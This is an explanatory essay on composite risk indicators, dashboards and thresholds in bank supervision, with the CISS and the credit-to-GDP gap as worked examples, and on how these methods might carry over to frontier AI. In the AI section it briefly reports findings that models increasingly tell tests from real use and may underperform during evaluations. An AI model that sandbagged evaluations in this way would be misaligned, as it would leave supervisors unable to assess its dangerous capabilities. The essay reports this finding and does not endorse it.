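# Composite risk indicator dashboards and supervisory judgement, from banking to frontier AI

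## What risk dashboards are and what supervisors use them for

A risk dashboard is a set of measurements that a supervisor reviews or publishes together to judge how much danger has built up in something it oversees. Financial regulators have the longest experience with dashboards. AI companies and the public bodies that oversee them now collect similar measurements of what the most capable AI models could help people do.

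Supervisors need to act before a disaster begins, because the disasters they try to prevent are rare and very damaging, but it is hard to know when to act. An order for banks to hold more capital comes too late if it is given a week before a panic, since raising capital takes time and few investors supply it to frightened banks, while the same order given five years early restrains lending with no visible benefit. Supervisors cannot directly measure how close the next crisis is, but they can measure things that tend to change before crises or as they begin. They have few past crises from which to learn what those things are. If a country has a banking crisis every thirty years, sixty years of good statistics will cover only two.

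### Indicators, composites, dashboards and thresholds

Doctors face a milder version of the problem, since no test measures how close a patient is to a heart attack. A doctor can measure blood pressure and cholesterol and ask about smoking. Each of these is an *indicator*, a measured quantity that serves as a sign of a risk nobody can observe directly. The page of the medical record that shows the readings side by side is a *dashboard*. The doctor may also enter the readings into a published formula to get one figure, such as a 12% chance of a heart attack within ten years. That figure is a *composite indicator*, a single number that a stated formula produces from several indicators. If the clinic offers medication to everyone at 10% or above, then 10% is its *threshold*, the value at which it treats a reading as a signal.

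Merging the readings into one score loses information. Two patients may both score 12%, one because he smokes heavily and the other because her blood pressure is dangerously high, and they need different treatment. A dashboard shows this difference, but the doctor must then weigh half a dozen readings in her head, and a colleague may weigh them differently. Supervisors often keep both the composite and the separate readings. The June 2025 dashboard from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), a European Union body for financial stability, opens with a composite indicator of systemic stress and an estimated probability of simultaneous default, followed by plain series such as bank lending to each sector of the economy.

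A threshold can produce two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a signal that no crisis follows, and a *missed crisis* is a crisis that no signal preceded. If the clinic lowers its threshold from 10% to 5%, it will medicate more people who would have stayed well anyway. If it raises the threshold to 20%, more people will have heart attacks without having received the medicine. Only a perfect indicator would avoid this trade-off. A patient who takes the medicine and stays well also looks like a false alarm, as does a banking system that a supervisor rescued in time. Supervisors therefore cannot tell from the record of signals and crises alone whether a warning was wrong or helped prevent a crisis.

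The best-known financial counterpart of blood pressure is the credit-to-GDP gap. It is a country's total credit as a share of its yearly economic output, minus the long-run trend of that share. If credit stands at 150% of output and the trend at 140%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The ESRB (2026) describes it as an early-warning signal of a possible credit bubble, particularly during an economic upswing. A wide gap does no damage in itself and may have harmless causes, such as more households gaining access to mortgages.

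### Supervising one firm and supervising a system

In firm-level, or *microprudential*, supervision, inspectors assess whether an individual bank could bear its losses. For a long time, people assumed that if every bank was sound, the banking system was too.

The assumption can fail when banks hold the same assets. Suppose ten banks hold large amounts of the same bond. Its price drops, and each bank sells some of its holding to protect itself, which is prudent for each one individually. The sales push the price down further, so all ten sell again. An inspector who had visited all ten a month earlier might have found each of them sound, because the danger came from their shared exposure, and one bank's accounts would not show that the others held the same bond.

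System-wide, or *macroprudential*, supervision looks for dangers of this sort. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes applying the methods of bank regulation to AI, divides the financial tools into two groups. Capital requirements, stress tests and disclosure rules strengthen individual institutions. The other tools address self-reinforcing processes and exposures that many institutions share. They are capital buffers that rise during booms, stricter rules for the institutions whose failure would do most harm, and advance plans for winding down a large bank.

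The financial crisis of 2008 led governments to take up the second task because it was a failure of the whole system. Institutions that looked separate held securities that depended on the same American mortgages, many of them relied on the same short-term lenders, and they got into trouble together. Most countries had supervisors for banks, insurers and securities markets, but few had a body with a duty to examine the connections between them. The United States responded by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the ESRB alongside three European authorities, one for banking, one for insurance and pensions and one for securities markets. The ESRB's stated purpose is to avoid "periods of widespread financial distress", which still allows a single badly run bank to fail. It may issue warnings and recommendations,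 and it must develop a risk dashboard with the three authorities.

System-wide supervisors rely on indicators more than bank inspectors do. An inspector can examine a bank's books and question its managers, but a financial system has no books or managers, so its supervisor has to assess it from statistics on credit, prices and the links between institutions. Mehta points out that regulators needed decades of reporting infrastructure before they could measure how the largest banks depend on one another.

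### From a number to an action

A reading changes nothing until somebody acts on it, and supervisors have tied readings to action in three ways.

An *automatic trigger* is a rule that requires a named body to take a named action when an indicator crosses a threshold. For example, a hospital may require a nurse who records a pulse above a certain value to call a doctor, whatever the nurse thinks of the patient's condition. Triggers are meant to prevent officials from delaying action. Booms are popular and any given warning may be false, so without a trigger there is nearly always a respectable reason to wait another quarter. However, a trigger also makes the decision depend on the indicator, including all its defects. Mehta argues that fixed thresholds encourage firms to stop just short of them or to move risk to where the indicator does not measure it.

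Under *guided discretion*, a formula produces a public reference value. Officials may depart from it, but they must explain their decisions publicly. Mehta treats the credit-to-GDP gap as such a guide, arguing that it cannot distinguish a dangerous credit boom from harmless financial growth and that its function is to make officials justify their decisions publicly against a common benchmark. How much this constrains officials depends on the quality of the reasons they must give. An authority that departs from the guide every year with the same explanation is effectively exercising unguided discretion.

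The loosest arrangement is *board deliberation*. The members of a board argue about what the dashboard means and decide what to do, but they don't have to act on any reading. This suits dangers that are new, or that show up in only one part of the data, where any formula would be premature. The ESRB even prints a disclaimer on its dashboard that the indicators are not an early-warning system and that users may not base "any mechanical form of inference" on them. Outsiders find it hard to hold such a board to account, because if it never committed itself to what would count as a signal, nobody can show afterwards that it ignored one.

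Supervisors can also combine these arrangements. In Mehta's own scheme for AI, backward-looking measures covering the last few weeks or quarters would set the ordinary level of control over a model, while a test result that crosses a threshold declared beforehand could trigger tighter controls at once.

### Two legal meanings of "systemic risk"

Financial law and AI law use the phrase "systemic risk" differently. EU financial law defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy and the working of the EU's internal market. Under this definition, every type of financial firm, market and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. The harm spreads from the financial system to people who may never have dealt with the bank that failed first.

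The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk in terms of a product, the general-purpose AI model. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the models. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

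| | Financial law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk arises | The financial system: its firms, markets and infrastructure | The capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models |
| Who or what suffers | The real economy and the internal market | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| How the harm spreads | Through the links and common holdings of institutions | Through the model's reach and the products that others build on it |

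The difference affects what a supervisor has to measure. In finance, a supervisor cannot measure systemic risk by looking at a single bank, because the risk depends on what the other banks hold and owe. Under the EU AI Act, the classification applies to an individual model, and one company's model can carry systemic risk even if no other company exists. The relevant indicators therefore describe what the model can do and how widely people use it, and need not cover its connections to rivals. The Act's standard for these indicators is demanding, because the thresholds and benchmarks that officials use should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

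The Act also defines its central term, high-impact capabilities, as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model. A model that easily met the threshold on release may fall below it two years later, even though it is no less capable of harm.

The financial meaning of "systemic risk" is also useful in AI, even though the AI Act's definition does not depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, observes that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at the same time. This is close to the case of the ten banks with the same bond. The report uses "systemic risks" in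 yet another sense, for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs or weakened human judgement, and notes that the AI Act uses the term differently.

### Frontier AI models and the trouble with measuring them

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing prose, writing code and answering questions about chemistry. *Frontier AI models* are the most capable of these at a given time. A *capability* is something a model can do and how well it can do it. Bengio and colleagues add "in specific conditions" to their definition, which matters because the same model may fail a task when it has to answer at once and succeed when it has more computing power to work through intermediate steps.

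*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, and *safeguards* are measures meant to prevent it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious patterns of use, and protect the model from theft. Misuse risk depends on more than capability. A model that can find security flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or a criminal exploit them. How much crime results depends on who has access, how well the safeguards work, and what else the criminal lacks. For biological weapons, this includes materials and a laboratory, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much such material barriers still hold people back.

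Supervisors of frontier AI have little history to go on. The doctor's formula rests on the records of many thousands of earlier patients, and financial regulators can at least pool data on crises from many countries. AI has already caused documented harm through scams, fake intimate images and assistance to cyberattackers. But for the graver dangers that may come with future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues find that the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Developers have had to make decisions before stronger evidence was available. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. They had no past catastrophe against which to check whether the tests measured the right thing.

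The AI measures also go out of date quickly, whereas a gap of 10 percentage points in the credit-to-GDP ratio meant roughly the same thing in 1995 as in 2005. Bengio and colleagues, covering evidence published before December 2025, report that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A test made of ten-minute tasks would have gone from difficult to easy within that year, which is less time than major legislation usually takes, and any threshold set on it would no longer have separated one new model from another.

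Even a new test may mislead. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Doctors can correct for a patient's blood pressure rising because a doctor is present, but nobody has a comparable correction for a model that performs below its ability during a test.

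All this worsens the timing problem that bank supervisors already have. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Mehta wants to borrow from banking but acknowledges that some features will not carry over. AI capability has no balance sheet for an auditor to check and no market price that trading partners continuously update as they reassess a company's risk. Its cycles run for weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles run for years. When buffers fail in finance, a central bank can lend freely to stop the panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous AI system that has already spread. Mehta also raises the resulting objection that ratios, tiers and buffers might bring "the appearance of rigour" to AI without the conditions that make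 them work in banking, and so create false assurance. Mehta replies that the proposed measures are provisional and that pilot exercises should calibrate them or prove them wrong. That plan is reasonable, but the paper reports no such exercise, and the objection stands until somebody runs one.

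## How indicators are chosen and combined into one number

### Choosing what to measure

The ESRB publishes an annex that explains what each indicator on its dashboard is meant to detect. It sorts the indicators into eight groups. Four cover macroeconomic risk (the state of the economy as a whole), credit risk (the chance that borrowers fail to repay), liquidity and funding risk (the chance that banks run short of cash), and market risk (sharp falls or swings in prices). Three more cover the solvency and profitability of financial firms, structural risk, and central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts. The last group holds the composite measures and the data on links between institutions. Within each group, the ESRB looks for indicators that are relevant to system-wide policy, have available data and, where possible, are forward-looking.

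The third principle needs its qualification because most economic statistics describe a quarter that has already ended. The ESRB gets round this by using the European Commission's forecasts of growth, unemployment and government debt, along with market prices, which reflect what traders expect. One such price is the premium on a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. The ESRB uses these premiums to estimate the probability that two or more large banking groups will default within the same year, based on a sample of 15 banks (ESRB methodological annex, 2024). The estimate reflects how fragile traders believe the system to be, so it will be too low if they underestimate the danger.

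Many of the indicators can signal risk whether they are high or low. Rapid growth in lending may mean that banks are lending to people who cannot repay, and slow growth may mean that banks are too weak to support the economy. Thin lending margins can encourage people to borrow too much, while wide ones can shut small firms out of credit. Even the credit-to-GDP gap can mislead, because the ratio rises when output falls in a recession, even if nobody has borrowed more. The ESRB adds that banks in the Czech Republic and Slovakia cleared bad loans off their books after the crises of the late 1990s, which distorts the gap for years afterwards.

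A formula that combines indicators into one number needs inputs that rise whenever the danger rises. Chavleishvili and Kremer (2021), in *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth*, make this the first assumption of their method for building stress indices. Loan growth would not meet it without some prior adjustment, because its meaning depends on whether the country is in a boom or a slump. An official looking at a chart of loan growth knows which it is and can read the chart accordingly, so more measures are suitable for a dashboard than for a composite.

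### One scale, a set of weights and a sum

The standard manual for combining indicators is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It deals with indices that rank countries on things such as innovation, but its advice also applies to risk. It sets out ten steps, from developing a theory of what the index should measure to presenting it. Two of these steps turn the chosen indicators into one number, first by putting them on a common scale and then by weighting and aggregating them.

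**Scaling.** A builder cannot add an interest rate to a volume of loans, so they usually convert each indicator to a *z-score* first. They subtract the indicator's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it normally varies. If an interest rate gap averages 0.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reading of 0.9 scores 2. But a crisis changes both the average and the standard deviation. Chavleishvili and Kremer showed this with ten years of data on the gap between what banks charge each other and what the US government pays on short-term debt. When they computed scores using only the data available at the time, several peaks appeared before the 2008 crisis. Most of those peaks almost disappeared when they used the whole decade's data.

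Ranking avoids most of this problem. The builder replaces each reading with the share of readings so far that were no higher, so a reading that equals or exceeds 900 of 1,000 observations scores 0.9. This method discards the size of the gaps between readings, on the assumption that their order carries the information, so a reading slightly above the old record and one at three times the old record both score 1.

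Scaling may also reflect a view about the subject. The handbook's running example, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, takes logarithms of telephone and electricity use, so an extra telephone counts for more in a country that has few than in one that has many.

**Weighting.** With equal weights, the choice of indicators determines how much each market counts. An index with three similar measures of mortgage lending and one of bank funding gives mortgages three times the influence. Some builders instead weight each market by its size or its estimated effect on the economy. The handbook describes a long-running dispute over whether to combine indicators at all. Supporters say that a summary figure can capture something real and gets the attention of policymakers. Opponents would stop at a good set of indicators, because they regard any weights as arbitrary. The handbook does not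 settle the dispute, and it says that building a composite "owes more to the craftsmanship of the modeller" than to accepted scientific rules.

The simplest way to combine indicators is a weighted average, which lets a good reading offset a bad one. Suppose two indicators have equal weight and run from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, and so do two readings of 0.5. The handbook calls this property *compensability* and advises builders either to correct for it or to keep it deliberately, as a feature of what they are measuring.

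Whether a low reading should cancel a high one depends on the risk. Plenty of capital offsets a bank's risky loans because it absorbs the losses, but a calm currency market does nothing for a mortgage lender that has run out of cash. The geometric mean, which multiplies two readings and takes the square root, reduces cancelling on a scale of achievement, where low is bad. It penalises a country for its weakest area, which is often what the builder wants. On a danger scale, where high is bad, it increases cancelling. Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary average. Taking the highest reading gives 0.9 and prevents cancelling, but then one faulty indicator can keep the alarm on indefinitely.

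Because the result depends so heavily on these choices, the handbook recommends that builders vary them to see how much the results change, and that they let users break the composite down into its parts. Mistakes are also hard to spot in a finished index. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland discontinued its financial stress index in 2016 after discovering errors in its construction that had exaggerated stress in real estate and securitisation markets. Oet, Bianco and colleagues' *Financial Stress Index*, which had presented the index as a tool for supervisors, now opens with a notice from the bank advising readers to treat the analysis with caution.

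### How the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress works

The ESRB's dashboard opens with the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS). Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca (2012) designed it to measure current strain in the euro area's financial system. Their paper, *CISS*, defines systemic stress as systemic risk that has already materialised.

They divided the financial system into five segments and allowed three measures for each. Each measure had to describe a whole market, be available daily or weekly with a delay of at most one day, and go back far enough to include several episodes of stress. These conditions exclude most of what a bank inspector would look at, such as loan quality, and leave mostly market prices.

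| Segment | Weight | The three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Money market | 19% | Volatility of the three-month rate at which banks lend to each other; gap between that rate and the French Treasury bill rate; banks' use of the central banks' overnight lending facility |
| Bond market | 22% | Volatility of German ten-year government bonds; extra yield on company bonds over government bonds; gap between the ten-year swap rate and government bond yields |
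| Equity market | 14% | Volatility of non-financial shares; their loss since the highest point of the past two years; how far shares and government bonds have begun to move in opposite directions |
| Financial intermediaries | 25% | Volatility of bank shares beyond that of the market; extra yield on financial firms' bonds over other firms' bonds; share price losses combined with low valuations |
| Foreign exchange | 20% | Volatility of the euro against the dollar, the yen and the pound |

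The weights come from the August 2012 version of the paper. Holló and colleagues used eight ways to estimate how strongly stress in each segment had depressed industrial production, then averaged the results. They report that different sets of such weights made little difference to the index.

The calculation first gives each measure a score between 0 and 1 according to its rank in its own history. From 2002 onwards, that history includes only data that existed at the time, because a fixed threshold cannot be used with an index whose past values change as new data arrive. To test for such changes, Holló and colleagues compared the index with a version that used the full sample. The two differed by 0.015 on average and by at most 0.076, in February 2008.

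The average of a segment's three scores is its *sub-index*. The five sub-indices then go into this formula:

CISS = (w∘s) C (w∘s)′

Here *s* is the list of the five sub-indices, *w* is the list of their weights, and *C* is a table of the correlations between the sub-indices at that time. The symbol ∘ means that each sub-index is multiplied by its own weight, and the prime mark turns a row of numbers into a column. For every ordered pair of sub-indices, including each one paired with itself, the formula multiplies the two weighted values by each other and by the correlation between the two sub-indices. It then adds up the 25 results.

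The formula comes from portfolio theory, where it gives the risk of a collection of investments. An investor whose shares all fall together carries more risk than one whose shares move independently, even if the shares are equally volatile. Similarly, the CISS rises further when stress hits all the markets at once.

Suppose five sub-indices each have a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0.8. Each weighted score is then 0.16, and the product of any two is 0.0256. If all the segments are perfectly correlated, all 25 products count in full and the CISS is 0.64, the square of 0.8. If the segments are uncorrelated, only the five products of a segment with itself count, and the CISS is 0.128. If every correlation is 0.5, it is 0.384. The same five readings can therefore produce an index value five times as high when the markets are perfectly correlated as when they are uncorrelated.

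Holló and colleagues measure correlations relative to 0.5 rather than each market's own average, so two segments count as moving together when both are above 0.5 or both are below it. Each week, the old estimate keeps 93% of its weight and the new observation gets 7%, so an observation loses half its influence in nine or ten weeks. Five segments therefore cannot all stay at 0.8 and remain uncorrelated for long. If markets move from a mixed state into joint stress, the index can keep rising for weeks after the sub-indices have levelled off. High correlation does not by itself indicate danger. Around 2005, the segments were highly correlated because they were all calm, and the index was very low.

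Readings can still cancel in the CISS, sometimes more strongly than in a plain average. Suppose one segment stays at 1.0 for many months while the other four stay at 0.1. The average is 0.28. Because the stressed segment is above 0.5 and the rest are below it, its correlation with each of them approaches −1. The terms that pair it with the others are therefore negative, and with equal weights the CISS falls to about 0.014. If the four calm segments then rise to 0.2 and stay there, the index drops further, to about 0.002, although no market has become calmer. Real markets seldom diverge this sharply, and the CISS is designed to discount stress confined to one segment. But a supervisor who reads only the composite could overlook a market in its worst state on record.

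Holló and colleagues extended the index back to 1987 and found that its peaks match well-known events, including the stock market crash of 1987, the European currency crisis of 1992, the attacks of September 2001 and the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The index hardly reacted to the bond market slump of 1994 or the Asian crisis of 1997, which they take to mean that those events did not spread through the euro area's financial system. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is largely the index itself, and a sceptic could say that the index missed both events. They also estimated a threshold of about 0.32, above which a typical upward shock to the index was followed by a fall of about 2.7% in industrial output within four months. Below it, shocks had no significant effect. They acknowledge that the years from 2007 to 2011 dominate this estimate. They also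 say that building a stress index involves "many arbitrary and subjective choices", while history offers only a handful of crises to test them on.

### The revised version and its tests

Central banks and market regulators in more than a dozen places, including Sweden, England, China and Colombia, have since based their own stress indices on the CISS. Kremer later revised the index with a new co-author, Chavleishvili, and the 2021 draft of their paper lists the changes. The index is now daily, and its history for the euro area starts in 1980. The inputs for the euro area and the United States are more alike. The formula drops the five sub-indices and combines all 15 measures directly, using 105 correlations instead of ten. Every measure has the same weight, because many people had found the old weights, which were based on estimated economic effects, arbitrary.

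Dropping the sub-indices removed an inconsistency that Holló and colleagues had admitted. They had picked the three measures in each segment to supply different information, but averaging the measures treats them as perfectly correlated. Equal weighting is less clearly an improvement. It is simpler and easier to defend in public, but it makes a segment's influence depend on how many of the 15 measures belong to it.

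*CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025) defines systemic stress as a state in which many stress measures are extremely high and strongly linked at the same time. Its main test uses *quantile regression* to estimate how bad the worst outcomes for economic growth, say the worst tenth, are likely to be, whereas an ordinary regression estimates how growth responds to stress on average. For those bad outcomes over the short term, the CISS consistently did better than the other financial indicators tested. Chavleishvili and Kremer also combined the daily index with less frequent economic data to estimate the current risk to growth before official figures appear, and this worked on data they had not used to fit the model.

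In *Vulnerable growth in the Euro Area*, Figueres and Jarociński (2020) had similarly found the CISS more informative about the risk of very low growth than indicators of single markets or a simple statistical summary of several such indicators. Both findings support measuring how widely stress has spread. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because Kremer helped to invent the index and the ECB published Figueres and Jarociński's paper in its series.

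A high reading does not always mean that finance caused a downturn. In the 2021 draft, a statistical model attributed most of the 2008–09 recession to financial stress but only a small part of the Covid-19 downturn, even though the index had risen sharply. Elevated stress has coincided with every US recession, but it has also sometimes occurred without one.

### Danielsson's objection

Danielsson (2017), in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, argues that the CISS is wrong at exactly the times that matter. The index, which runs from 0 to 1, was lowest in the five years before the crisis, when banks were making the decisions that led to the crash. It stood at 0.0818 in June 2007, when he dates the start of the crisis. It was at 0.7091 when Lehman failed in September 2008 and peaked at 0.8391 in December, when in his view the worst was over.

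The reply to Danielsson is that the CISS measures present stress and does not forecast. Its designers said so from the start, and he accepts that nobody meant it to predict crises. His claim that the worst was over by December 2008 is also open to dispute, since in the model of Holló and colleagues the loss of output is greatest about four months after a shock to the index. A peak late in 2008 is therefore reasonable for a measure of damage in progress.

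The reply implies that supervisors can't treat a low reading as evidence of safety. Theory suggests that it may even be a sign of danger. Kubitza's *Tackling the Volatility Paradox* starts from the prediction that a financial system becomes fragile while volatility is low, since quiet markets encourage people to take on risk. Seven of the 15 measures in the original CISS track volatility, so the index should be low while fragility is building up. Danielsson quotes an ESRB recommendation to use the index when deciding whether to maintain, reduce or release the extra capital that banks build up in good times, and warns that capital would then fall when it ought to rise. Cutting capital during a boom because the index is low would be a serious mistake. The problem is smaller if officials act only on high readings, as a sign that losses have arrived and banks need to draw on the capital.

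Danielsson's second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the index is given to four decimal places without a margin of error. It jumped from 0.1844 to 0.3198 around the Brexit vote of June 2016, and nobody can tell whether the change meant anything. He adds that the numbers seem to show only order, so that 0.32 is worse than 0.18 by some unknown amount. The index's design supports this point, because its first step replaces values with ranks, which discards the distances between them.

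Chavleishvili and Kremer later supplied part of what he asked for. They repeatedly reshuffled data from a calm period to see how high the index might go by chance in normal conditions. With 1992 to 2006 as the calm period, the American index had to exceed 0.123 before they would reject the hypothesis of normal conditions at the 1% level. This test can show that a reading is abnormal, but it doesn't provide a margin of error for comparing one high reading with another. The choice of calm period is also a judgement, and theirs includes the years just before the crisis.

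### Measuring vulnerability

A supervisor who wants warning of a crisis years ahead needs an index of vulnerability. *Signaling systemic risk*, a summary by the financial research company Macrosynergy, explains that a systemic crisis occurs when a shock hits a vulnerable system. Stress indicators pick up the shock, while a vulnerability indicator moves slowly and should be high long before the crisis.

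The ECB's domestic cyclical systemic risk indicator is an index of this second kind. Its builders divided financial vulnerability into categories and chose the measure with the best early-warning record in each. They then put the measures on a common scale and combined them in a weighted sum. According to the ECB's *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term*, the index is meant to show the build-up of risk early enough for preventive action. Macrosynergy reports that on past data such indices would have shown vulnerability years before crises. Those good results are partly due to the builders choosing measures for their early-warning record.

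Economists at the ECB and elsewhere use the two kinds of index side by side. *Can monetary policy ignore financial stability risks*, from SUERF, a European network of central bankers and economists, describes euro area financial conditions using the systemic risk indicator for imbalances that build up over the financial cycle and the CISS for current stress. In mid-2007, a supervisor with only the CISS would have seen little stress. A vulnerability index could have shown danger, but not whether the crisis was a month or three years away.

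The plain sum also brings back the problem of low readings cancelling high ones. The ESRB's annex warns that a country with both overvalued houses and heavily indebted households may be heading for a credit bubble. The combination is dangerous because a fall in house prices does most harm where many people owe large mortgages. If one country scores 0.9 for house prices and 0.1 for household debt, and another scores 0.5 for both, a sum with equal weights gives each country 0.5. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, which fits the ESRB's warning better. But multiplying would also give a very low score to a country with extreme household debt and fairly priced houses, even though its supervisor would have reason to worry about that debt if unemployment rose.

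## How an indicator is tested and its threshold set

One way to choose between two indicators, or two formulas, is to check which would have given better warning of past crises. A *back-test* compares an indicator's past readings with the dates of those crises and counts the signals that a given threshold would have produced.

### Counting signals against crises

In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) back-tested indicators at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They wanted a guide for the extra capital that banks build up in good times. Their data covered 36 countries, in some cases from 1960, and included 49 banking crises. They tried several thresholds for each indicator. A signal counted as correct if a crisis began within the next three years, and as a false alarm if none did. They ignored the first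 two years of each crisis because a warning would have come too late.

The test uses a three-year window because an indicator may show that banks have become vulnerable but cannot show in which quarter a panic will start. In its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, put Britain's credit-to-GDP gap at 2.8 percentage points in the third quarter of 2004. The crisis began exactly three years later, so a threshold of 2 would have given a warning just inside the window. The gap did not clearly pass 10 until early 2007. A threshold of 10 also counts as a success, because one signal anywhere in the window is enough, but banks get up to a year to raise the extra capital and would not have had it in time.

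The count produces two error rates. The missed-crisis rate (type 1 error) is the share of all crises that the indicator missed, and the false-alarm rate (type 2 error) is the share of all calm quarters in which it gave a false alarm. The *noise-to-signal ratio* is the false-alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught, and lower is better. With a threshold of 10, the gap missed 33% of crises and gave false alarms in 11% of calm quarters, so its ratio was 11 divided by 67, or about 16%.

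This way of counting favours indicators that fluctuate a lot. If an indicator went off at random in 11% of quarters, it would still go off at least once before about three-quarters of crises, because it would have twelve chances each time. The credit-to-GDP gap benefits much less from chance, since it moves slowly and its signals come in long runs. The counting also penalises the gap for signalling early. According to *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), a later BIS article, the gap tends to give its first signals five to seven years before a crisis, and the early ones count as false alarms even though the danger was real.

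### Weighing one error against the other

Kaminsky and Reinhart, whose 1999 work on early warning became a model for later studies, judged indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache objected in the same year that a policymaker may mind a missed crisis much more than a false alarm. Alessi and Detken later applied and extended this idea. It leads to a *loss function*, which a supervisor tries to make as small as possible:

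L = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of calm periods with a false alarm)

The weight θ (theta) runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how much the supervisor minds missing a crisis. The error rates that Drehmann and colleagues published for the credit-to-GDP gap, based on 36 crises, give these losses:

| Threshold (points) | Crises missed | False alarms | L if θ = 0.2 | L if θ = 0.5 | L if θ = 0.8 |
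|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 38% | 0.326 | 0.245 | 0.164 |
| 4 | 17% | 29% | 0.266 | 0.230 | 0.194 |
| 6 | 25% | 21% | 0.218 | 0.230 | 0.242 |
| 8 | 31% | 16% | 0.190 | 0.235 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 33% | 11% | 0.154 | 0.220 | 0.286 |
| 12 | 47% | 8% | 0.158 | 0.275 | 0.392 |
| 14 | 58% | 5% | 0.156 | 0.315 | 0.474 |

A supervisor who weights the two error rates equally should choose a threshold of 10, and one with a θ of 0.8 should choose 2. A θ of 0.65 is already enough to make 2 the best choice. With equal weights, the thresholds from 4 to 10 are nearly tied, so the data alone give little reason to prefer one of them.

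Supervisors can also ignore the indicator. If they never act, they miss every crisis and L equals θ. If they always act, every calm period is a false alarm and L equals 1 − θ. With a θ of 0.9, always acting gives a loss of 0.1, while the lowest loss from using the gap is 0.137. A supervisor who gives crises that much weight should therefore ignore the gap and make banks hold the extra capital permanently. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, an early draft on early warning indicators, similarly argue that if an indicator carries no information, the only sensible policies are to act always, which amounts to a higher minimum requirement, or never.

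Their draft also helps to show what θ stands for. They treat the supervisor's choice as a comparison of costs, and their result implies that

θ / (1 − θ) = (p × B) / ((1 − p) × C)

Here *p* is the share of periods that come before a crisis, *B* is what the supervisor saves by acting before one, net of the action's cost, and *C* is the cost of acting when no crisis is coming. If *p* is 4%, equal weights (θ = 0.5) assume that *B* is 24 times *C*, so they are not a neutral choice. Nobody has good estimates of *B* and *C*. Drehmann and Juselius cite simulations in which realistic values could justify giving almost all the weight to missed crises or almost all of it to false alarms.

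Drehmann and colleagues avoided choosing a θ by looking for the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that caught at least two-thirds of crises. Without that condition, minimising the ratio would tend to select thresholds that the indicator rarely reaches. For the gap, it would have selected 14, which missed more than half of the crises. The two-thirds minimum is still a choice about how many missed crises to accept, but they report that using a half or three-quarters would not have changed their main conclusions.

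Another approach is to judge an indicator across all thresholds at once. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the share of crises caught against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A useless indicator produces a diagonal line, because lowering its threshold adds correct signals and false alarms at the same rate. Its *area under the curve* (AUC) is 0.5. A perfect indicator has an AUC of 1, and its curve reaches the top left corner, where it catches every crisis without a false alarm. When each reading counts separately, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reading from before a crisis is higher than a randomly chosen one from a calm period. The AUC is a fair way to compare indicators when nobody knows θ, but a supervisor must still pick a threshold to use one.

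### What a signal means when crises are rare

Suppose 4% of years come just before a crisis, and an indicator flags 80% of those years and 20% of the others. In 1,000 years, 40 come just before a crisis, and the indicator flags 32 of them. It also flags 192 of the other 960. Only 32 of the 224 flagged years, about 14%, come just before a crisis.

The 80% figure is the chance of a signal given a crisis, and 14% is the chance of a crisis given a signal. People easily confuse the two. The signal is still informative, since it raises the chance of a crisis from 4% to 14%, while the chance in a year without a signal is only 1%. A supervisor could reasonably respond to a 14% chance with a mild precaution, but a measure that stopped most lending would be hard to defend, because no crisis would follow six out of seven signals.

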